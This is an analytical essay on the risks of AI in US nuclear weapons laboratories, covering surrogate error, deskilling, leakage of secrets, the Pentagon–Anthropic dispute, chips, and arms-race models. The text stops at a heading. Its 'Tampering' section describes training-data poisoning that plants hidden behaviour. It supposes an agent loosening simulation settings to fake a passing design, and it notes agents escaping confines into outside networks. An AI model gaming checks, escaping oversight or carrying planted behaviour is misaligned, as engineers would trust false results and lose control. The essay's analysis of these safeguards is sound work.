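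Searching for the best design makes the problem worse. If engineers screen a million designs with a surrogate and keep the ones with the best predictions, they will tend to pick designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. The error on the chosen designs will therefore usually be larger than the average error.

The standard safeguard is to rerun the best candidates in the full simulation, as NNSA did for Aires Tide, and then to test the object. This works well for a nose cone, but the nuclear part of a warhead does not get a full-scale test, and the full simulation is hard to check if the design is unfamiliar.

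US warhead designers compare the margin by which a part should exceed its requirement with the uncertainty in that margin. If the margin is 6 units and the uncertainty is 3, the ratio is a comfortable 2. Suppose a surrogate adds an independent uncertainty of 4 that nobody notices. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the true uncertainty is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ and the ratio is only 1.2, but the certification documents would still list it as 2. No laboratory appears to have reported an error of this kind in a weapon. It is also unclear how much the laboratories use surrogates in certification, if at all.

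### Deference and fading skill

NNSA responds to most worries about AI error by saying that people remain in charge. That only helps if those people can still spot an error. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and the best recent studies of it come from medicine.

A course on using AI did not make doctors immune to errors in AI advice in a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues posted in 2025. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken the course and diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for doctors who saw the correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

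People who rely on AI can also lose skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for bowel growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. After they had got used to the tool, their rate in examinations without it was 22.4%. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI and their workload may have changed too, so AI may not have caused the whole decline.

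People who rely on AI while still learning a skill may never acquire it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group hadn't finished the work significantly faster. Within that group, those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. The study came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants, so a result unfavorable to them is easier to believe.

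None of these people designed weapons. Automation bias is probably a smaller problem in warhead design than in a timed exercise, because a design passes through several teams over years and a reviewer who doubts a number can spend a week checking it. Loss of skill may be a larger problem. The United States has few experienced warhead designers left, and their successors learn partly by doing the routine calculations that a laboratory would naturally hand to AI first.

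Managers can add to the pressure. One defence official told Vincent that staff who bring in work they haven't run through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office." The official was describing ordinary Pentagon work and wanted people to learn a new skill, but in a laboratory the same rule would leave nobody practising the old method.

Changing models brings a further risk, because staff gradually learn where one model tends to go wrong, and the next may go wrong in other places. Lauren Kahn, who studies automation bias, told Scientific American that she expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the Pentagon's move away from Claude, because people would be watching for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

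Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapons, which is a better safeguard than individual caution. If each laboratory misses a serious error 10% of the time, and they miss errors independently, both will miss it only 1% of the time. But if both consult the same AI model and its output misleads them in the same way, the chance that both miss it could approach 10%. All three nuclear laboratories already share the OpenAI model on Venado. Having one team work without AI would restore some independence, but no laboratory appears to have announced a rule requiring this.

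### Secrets in the weights

Sandia's researchers worry that Chandler could repeat passages it has memorised, a risk that has been known for years. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported recovering more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, including people's names and contact details. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document. GPT-2's training data came from the public web, but a model trained on weapons records could reveal far more damaging information.

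The main alternative is to leave the secrets out of the model and let it look them up. German describes how contractors build such systems for the US government, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Software cuts the documents in a secure library into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
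2. When an analyst asks a question, the software turns it into a vector $q$ in the same way.
3. Among the passages she has clearance to read, it picks those whose vectors $d$ have the highest value of

$$\frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

4. The language model receives those passages along with the question and writes an answer. Many systems delete the exchange afterwards.

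| | Training on the secret data | Retrieval from a secure library |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secrets are | Spread through the model's weights | In documents outside the model |
| Who might reach them | Potentially anyone who can use the model | People with clearance for that library |
| How to remove a document | Usually by retraining | By deleting the file |
| Main weakness | The model may repeat what it memorised | The model may miss patterns spread over thousands of documents |

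Retrieval is much safer, but it gives up some of the benefit of using secret data. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, called this "kind of a Catch-22" in an interview with German. A model can't learn enough from the data to be useful without also retaining too much secret information. A laboratory that wants help interpreting decades of test measurements may find that looking up a few passages isn't enough.

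Neither method stops people from combining harmless facts into a secret. Suppose one document gives the delivery date of a furnace, another advertises for specialists in a certain metal, and a third records travel between two sites. A reader might work out from all three where a laboratory plans to make a new part. US classification rules therefore allow officials to classify a compilation of facts that aren't secret individually.

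People could piece together sensitive information from scattered sources before AI. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had assembled largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A language model with access to a whole archive could make such connections much faster, and its user might be cleared to read every document involved. A laboratory can log what people ask and review what leaves the network, but a reviewer who sees one answer at a time may not notice what the answers reveal together.

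Outsiders may also steal data from the systems around a classified network. According to CSIS, much AI work takes place in less restricted settings, such as shared cloud tools and areas where staff prepare data for training. A thief looking for an AI company's model might obtain information about nuclear work. Officials might also mistake ordinary commercial espionage for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and respond far more aggressively than the theft warranted. CSIS recommends restricting the most sensitive data to the laboratories themselves, which would reduce both dangers but limit what outside partners could contribute.

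### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A laboratory can lose a working model because of a dispute between its supplier and its government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that talks with Anthropic broke down that September over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. Pentagon officials say Anthropic gave them 25 pages of restrictions, which months of argument reduced to two: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons.

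According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without people, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It added that, to its knowledge, these exceptions hadn't affected a single government mission. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use AI in those ways but wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, cites a Washington Post report that the two sides had also debated whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States.

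On 27 February 2026, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that day, supposedly with the same two restrictions. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The dispute was therefore probably more about who decides what falls under the two restricted uses than about the uses themselves.

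Another of Anthropic's rules matters more for a weapons laboratory. Since June 2024, Reason reports, the company's usage policy has barred customers from using its models to design or produce weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained about this on television on 20 November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking who was in his department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Yet Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* lists nuclear deterrence among the fields in which Claude would help Livermore's roughly 10,000 staff. This work may be compatible with the policy, since deterrence includes a lot of computing and safety analysis that doesn't involve designing anything. Neither Anthropic nor Livermore appears to have explained which deterrence work the policy allows.

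The ban reached the laboratories quickly. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore and the civilian laboratory Lawrence Berkeley among Claude's users. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Buntz's *Can your lab still use Claude?* (2026) reported that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using it without risking their government work. FedScoop later inferred from published lists of AI uses that the Energy Department's laboratories might be removing Claude. The department doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its review, so it is unclear whether Livermore still has Claude. Los Alamos was in a better position because its classified model came from OpenAI.

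Courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one violated the company's right to free speech, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling covers work for the Defense Department but not the government as a whole, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports.

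On 18 November the government asked the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, Claude might not return to the Pentagon. Emil Michael ruled out Anthropic's return in October (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

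Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than six months. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, although officials had told the New York Times in August that the figure was close to 100%. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. Changing suppliers can also mean changing hardware. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reports that intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run the latest models from OpenAI and others, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones. The White House chief of staff reportedly approved an exception for the National Security Agency.

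Using several suppliers helps protect a laboratory from suddenly losing a model it relies on. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because it didn't depend on a single language model for any part of its work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Keeping a model's weights on site also helps. In June, a government order led Anthropic to disable its newest models (PBS, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*), and customers who reached them through a cloud service lost access. A laboratory with the weights on its own machine would have been technically able to keep running them. But an old model falls behind, and each replacement needs testing on the laboratory's own problems before engineers can trust it.

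### Chips built for AI

The laboratories also depend on chip makers, whose main customers now want chips for AI rather than for physics simulations. Simulations generally need double precision, which stores about 16 significant digits, while AI works well with far fewer. Suppose a program starts with a pressure of 100 million and adds 1 a million times. Double precision gives the correct answer, 101 million. Single precision stores only about seven digits, so each addition rounds back to 100 million and the pressure never changes.

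Steve Monk, who manages high-performance computing at Sandia, calls the outlook for suitable chips "a bit stressful" in Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. Sandia uses its machines to simulate, for example, how a hypersonic nuclear weapon moves through the atmosphere. Chip analyst Ian Cutress says Nvidia's Rubin chips are, by some measures, slower at double-precision work than their predecessors. Los Alamos's next two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, will use chips from that family. Nvidia says it remains committed to scientific computing, and its rival AMD is releasing a version of its chips for science. Programmers can also imitate double precision by combining several less precise calculations, but this takes extra work and doesn't suit every program.

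Sandia has been testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up, as a possible alternative, though a start-up may be less likely than Nvidia to exist in ten years. The chips passed a set of general tests in May 2026, and a decision on whether to try them on problems closer to nuclear weapons work was due in the autumn. If good double-precision machines became scarce, AI would have made it harder to run the simulations that engineers need to check a surrogate's answers.

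### Tampering, and agents that exceed their instructions

Somebody could corrupt a model's training data or alter its weights so that the model behaved normally in tests but gave wrong answers under particular conditions. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of quite different sizes. The result suggests that a large training set offers little protection by itself. It doesn't show that anyone could make a frontier model give subtly wrong answers about physics, because the planted behaviour was harmless and the largest model had only 13 billion parameters.

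The appeals court accepted a similar concern about suppliers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. A supplier can't remotely change a model on an air-gapped computer, but any limits or flaws from training are already in the weights. The armed guards who took o3 to Los Alamos could protect it only during the trip, not from flaws introduced in training.

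AI agents bring a different danger because they act without a person approving each step. An agent told to make a design pass a simulation might loosen the simulation's settings instead of improving the design. The design would appear to pass, and engineers might not notice the problem unless they checked what the agent had changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that in 2026 some AI agents escaped their confines and broke into outside companies' networks. Nobody appears to have reported such an incident in a weapons laboratory.

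An air gap makes it much harder for an agent to reach the outside world, but it doesn't stop the agent from altering files inside the classified network, where the most valuable data are. Laboratories can limit which files an agent may change, record its actions in a place it can't edit, and repeat important results on a separate system. These measures work if somebody reads the records. Monitoring an agent that takes thousands of actions a day would require either other software or more staff, and adding staff would reduce the time savings the laboratory hoped for.

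### Would the work stop today?

By the switch-off test, there is strong public evidence that the US nuclear laboratories use AI, and some that they depend on it for particular tasks, but none that they rely on it. Los Alamos has had a frontier model on its classified network only since August 2025. Before then, the laboratories designed and maintained weapons with simulation programs that they still use. If somebody switched the model off tomorrow, staff would lose a popular tool for coding, planning and searching, and some projects would probably fall behind schedule. Gary Grider's remark about how fast people at Los Alamos became dependent on it is the strongest statement to the contrary, but he didn't name a task they could no longer do without it.

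The ban on Claude was close to a real switch-off test. The Pentagon needed more than half a year to move its classified work off the model, which is good evidence that it depended on Claude. But it switched to other AI models, so it never found out whether its staff could manage without any. Livermore would be a more relevant case, but the public doesn't know whether it lost Claude. No official appears to have blamed a missed weapons deadline on the ban, which is weak evidence that the ban did little damage there.

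Reliance on AI would probably appear in schedules before anyone noticed it in people's skills. NNSA planned the W80-4 before any of the three laboratories had a staff chatbot, so the warhead's original schedule can't have assumed one. If engineers could meet a later warhead's deadline only by using AI, they would clearly be relying on it.

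## Does AI in weapons research set off a race?

The argument that AI in weapons laboratories will set off a race has four steps:

1. State B can't see how far state A's laboratories have got.
2. B's government is more afraid of underestimating A than of overestimating it, so it plans for the worst.
3. B speeds up its own research and drops checks that take time, such as design reviews and flight tests.
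4. A notices a bigger budget or a boastful speech in B, can't tell whether B is catching up or pulling ahead, and does the same.

The second step can be sensible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government sees a 20% chance that its rival is ahead, and thinks being caught unprepared would be ten times as bad as running a programme it turned out not to need. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 1 for the programme. The government goes ahead, although it thinks the rival is probably not ahead. If the rival reasons in the same way, both countries end up with programmes, and each has more reason to suspect the other than before.

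When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour may feel less safe and arm too, so both spend more without becoming safer, even if neither wants a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is worse when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction is especially hard to make in research, because a laboratory that gets better at simulating an ageing warhead also gets better at simulating a new one. According to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

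AI could make the third step more likely. If it speeds up design and production, testing and certification will take up most of the remaining time, so a government in a hurry will have little else to cut.

### Two models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) formalized a similar argument as a game-theoretic model in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for teams building advanced AI, but thought it would also fit other races in which being first brings a large advantage.

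Each team has a capability $x$, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and $\mu$. It chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so its score is

$$x - s,$$

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets $1 - e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between them. If $e = 1$, losing is as bad as a disaster.

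Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. With $n$ teams, the results are as follows, with any value above 1 counting as 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, every team chooses $s = \mu/(en)$.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$.
- If everybody knows everything, the leading team chooses $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability over the second team.

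For two hostile states with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the first formula gives $s = 1$, the second $s = x/2$ and the third $s = \Delta$. The third makes sense because a follower that takes no precautions scores its full capability, so the leader stays ahead only if its safety level does not exceed its lead in capability.

| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster if nobody knows anything | If each knows only its own capability | If both know both |
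|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.1 | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

States that know their rival's capability can therefore relax if they are far apart, but they cut their precautions if they are close. In this example the second effect is larger on average, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information".

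Enmity and the number of competitors also matter. If $e$ falls to 0.5, so that losing is only half as bad, the averages drop to 0%, 19% and 23%. If a third equally hostile state joins the original two, they rise to 33%, 50% and 53%.

In this model a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a state with the score $k_1 = x_1 - s_1$ beats one with the score $k_2$ with probability

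$$P = \frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1) + \exp(m k_2)},$$

where $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if $m = 1$, 77% if $m = 6$ and 98% if $m = 20$.

In the model, the curse of too much information holds only in decisive races between hostile states. In the plotted case, where enmity is high (0.9), knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous when $m$, the race's decisiveness, is above 6 and safer when it is below. Luck changes the result because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. As $m$ approaches zero, neither state takes any risk.

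The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which $m$ is infinite, and Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same result there. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the decisiveness of a race to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. If they are right, openness should do more good in the early search for a new kind of weapon than in the final stage before it works.

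Both models also assume that a disaster harms everyone. This fits an escaped pathogen well, but a warhead that fails because engineers skipped a check mainly harms the state that owns it. A state has less reason to neglect safety if its mistakes would help its rival. The models may therefore exaggerate the danger of much of the nuclear laboratories' work.

Other assumptions make the models too optimistic. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness add to the risk, the race became more dangerous, because each state's caution provided only part of the total safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes another model, in which a very hostile state that is behind may gamble by using a risky technology early.

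### When would the weaker side strike first?

A state losing a race can also attack to stop its rival from finishing. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal, and the other country can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI.

Let $L$ be what the weaker country expects to lose if it waits, and $C$ what it expects to lose if it attacks, including any retaliation. It has a reason to attack only if

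$$L > C.$$

If AI brings gradual gains, the leader's advantage grows slowly and the weaker country has time to adapt. To use invented numbers again, $L$ might be 10 and $C$ 40, so the weaker country waits. If AI brings an abrupt gain that gives the leader a decisive advantage, $L$ might jump to 80, and attacking becomes the smaller loss. In both cases the leader wants to keep its lead, because AI is useful even without a military rival.

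For a country facing a nuclear power, $C$ would be enormous if it bombed a laboratory but much smaller if it quietly sabotaged a data centre. Some researchers want to build deterrence on this difference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. But the threat is believable only if $C$ is small for sabotage, and a small $C$ would also tempt a government to sabotage a rival it had misjudged.

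Most weapons research looks much more like the gradual case, since testing and manufacturing limit how fast new weapons can reach the armed forces. Cyber weapons are the main exception. But if the weaker country wrongly expected a sudden jump, it would have the same reason to attack as if the jump were real.

### Three races against a misjudged rival

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove the early American effort, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing about 0.4% of US GDP, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

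Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Its army had concluded in 1942 that one would come too late to affect the war, and its physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. American investigators found strong evidence of this in captured papers in Strasbourg in November 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it because the German threat had gone.

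It is hard to say how much harm the mistake did, because the United States might have built the bomb later anyway. But the mistake helped produce a weapon in time to be used against Japan, where two bombs killed well over 100,000 people. In 1947 Einstein told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence for the first two steps of the argument and weaker evidence for the rest. Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the decision to go ahead with the first test as a sacrifice of safety. But physicists had already done calculations suggesting that such a disaster was very unlikely. Germany also didn't speed up in response. Its physicists knew so little about the American project that several of them at first refused to believe the news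 from Hiroshima.

In the missile gap of the late 1950s, both sides did respond. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and could have hundreds by 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would decide they couldn't catch up and make concessions. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, while the United States had 40.

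By the mid-1960s the United States had built around 1,000 missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force and overtook the Americans by about 1970. The original mistake can't explain all of this, since the United States built most of its missiles after Washington had learned of the mistake. By then the programmes had factories, budgets and supporters in Congress. It was also largely a race to build more of an existing weapon, which makes it a less exact precedent for a capabilities race.

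The third mistake concerned biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials wrongly suspected that the American programme had continued in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later wrote that US double agents had fed Moscow false hints that it had. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, partly in closed cities left off most maps. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said they put performance before safety partly because they feared America would catch up. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

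The Soviet case comes closest to the full argument because it combined secret research, a worst-case assumption, weaker safety and deaths. But no other country was racing against the Soviet Union. The worst-case assumption also suited the officials who ran the programme, so it may have been partly an excuse.

Governments have underestimated their rivals too. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Western governments also had little idea of the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. A government that stopped planning for the worst would sometimes badly underestimate a rival.

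Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that openness calms states that are far apart in a race and alarms those that are close. Satellite pictures would probably have calmed the missile race if they had come sooner. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and set off a space race. President Eisenhower, who had been in no hurry, gave the American satellite programme priority. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without starting a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate their model, however, so the examples don't test it.

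### Three reasons to doubt the argument

NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, thinks fast design will discourage rivals. In War on the Rocks, he calls comparisons with the nuclear build-ups of the Cold War "inapt" because the United States is competing in science and manufacturing, not in numbers of warheads. For example, a new weapon may be worth its cost to Russia if the United States needs ten years to field a counter, but Russia may not bother if a two-year response would remove most of the advantage.

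This argument is coherent, and the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests when it would hold. A rival tends to give up if it can see that it is far behind, and to try harder if it is close behind. Williams's argument therefore depends on the American lead being large and visible. Aires Tide makes the lead visible but is weak evidence that the United States could field a new warhead quickly. Rivals also can't tell whether a laboratory that can respond quickly to new weapons will wait for them to build theirs first, particularly when its administrator says he wants weapons beyond those already planned. An American technical effort has prompted novel weapons before. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear delivery systems as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

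The competition can be dangerous even if it is only a capabilities race. Emery-Xu and colleagues focus on this kind of race because developing a new technology can cause a disaster even if no war follows.

A second objection is that militaries adopt AI too slowly for a small lead to matter. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and calls such a lead "effectively meaningless" because armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told it that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to existing systems.

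In the second model, slow adoption means low decisiveness, so states have less reason to cut corners on research or to strike first. But even if the objection is right, the race may only move from the laboratory to the installation of AI, where states can also skip checks. The Pentagon concluded in its January 2026 strategy that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief. Officials who reason this way are already close to the third step of the argument.

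Others worry that talk of a race helps to create one. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that policymakers who don't know what AI weapons can do may overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and that rivals then respond to each other's investments. Their paper is about weapons that use AI to choose targets, but the reasoning applies at least as well to research, which outsiders can see even less of.

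The missile gap gives some support to the view that talk of a race can cause one, because Khrushchev's boasts helped produce the American missiles he was trying to prevent. Laboratories seeking budgets and companies seeking contracts also benefit when politicians believe in a race. But talk can't be the whole cause, because China and the United States would each have reasons to worry about the other's weapons research even if nobody used the word "race".

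### How the United States and China react to each other

In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and warned that it aimed to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. Congress has banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, and in February the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies.

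American experts also disagree about China's unseen AI capabilities. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the security specialist Alex Stamos says that China may well have private models that are "really, really good", and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. If so, China's public models are a lagging indicator of what it can do. Pukar Hamal, who runs an AI security company, replies that China lacks the best chips and enough data to compete with the leading models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Axios observes that much of the debate is about the risk of a future surprise, and security dilemmas usually begin with that kind of fear.

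China responds most visibly on chips. The US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing quietly steered its large technology firms away from them to support Chinese chipmakers. On 16 November 2026, Washington announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

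This is good evidence that the two governments react to each other over AI, but it mostly concerns chips and commercial models. There is much less evidence from weapons laboratories. Williams wants new nuclear weapons soon enough to "influence adversary decision-making", and a senior State Department official has defended preparations for nuclear tests by pointing to suspected Chinese tests. Both are American statements about rivals, and neither shows that China's use of AI caused anything. There appears to be no public evidence that a weapons laboratory in either country skipped a check because of the other country's AI.

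### Limits on tests

Tests are easier to limit than research because other countries can detect many of them. Seismometers can pick up underground explosions, and satellites can detect missile launches. Most governments also hesitate to depend on a weapon they have never tested, so a limit on tests can hold back a new weapon without anyone inspecting a laboratory's files. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to do this for nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it.

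A test ban would restrain new weapons much less if AI made simulations of unfamiliar designs as trustworthy as those of existing warheads. A state can also muffle a small underground explosion to make it harder to detect, and it can test a cyber weapon on its own computers without anyone noticing.

### The difficulty of inspecting software

Arms-control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off.

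Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory point out that nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers examine a neural network's internal parts to try to work out what it has learned, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Somebody can also copy a model onto a drive in minutes, whereas making a missile requires a factory. The same model can do both civilian and military work.

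Fujimoto and Benz see the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. Decades of negotiation produced no formal inspection system, because both companies and governments do biological research, most of that research has peaceful uses, and the ability to do it has spread around the world. They expect military AI to be harder still. Models also change so fast that negotiators might finish a treaty about technology that nobody uses any more.

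Their main proposal is to limit computing power only for military AI, leaving civilian research unrestricted, and to monitor each country's use with tamper-resistant equipment. They admit they are only guessing that more computing power makes military AI more dangerous, and they want researchers to test this first. Even if they are right, a laboratory could train a narrow model on its own weapons records with very little computing power, so a limit would be least effective against the kind of secret model most likely to exist.

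Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest regulating systems by what they do. A system would need extra oversight if it met two conditions:

1. It can't work without modern AI, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets or performing badly in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. The AI helps to choose targets or advises on the use of lethal force.

This definition is clearer than most older ones, but software that designs a warhead wouldn't meet its second condition. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI as systems that military institutions develop, operate or use. Taken literally, their definition could leave out some work at Los Alamos, which a contractor runs for a civilian department. Researchers who want arms control to cover weapons design would have to include it deliberately.

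Fujimoto and Benz cite critics of arms control who argue that openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, that an agreement can upset a balance of power that was keeping the peace, or that no treaty can change conflicting interests. Political conditions for arms control are also poor. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz reply that states should at least start with talks and confidence-building measures, and that scientists can help, as they did through the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War.

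### Telling rivals some of the truth

A government could calm a rival by disclosing selected facts, such as which kinds of weapon it isn't working on or which checks it still requires. The two models imply that it should be careful about what it reveals, because proof of a large lead may persuade the rival to stop, but proof of a small one may make it hurry. Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to decide when to reveal a secret capability.

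The bigger obstacle is that a rival has little reason to believe the disclosure. Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet missile force, and Soviet officials didn't believe the United States had given up biological weapons. Letting foreigners inspect the site can make a government's claims more convincing, but it risks giving away design information.

The leading state could also share some of its discoveries in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the international agency that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, models a deal in which the weaker state accepts such an offer and agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The deal can sometimes last without enforcement because both sides gain from keeping it. But if being first brings very large rewards, it works only when the gap between the two states falls within certain ranges. It would also be hard to apply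 to warhead design, where the discoveries worth sharing are often the ones a government most wants to keep secret.

### The US–China talks

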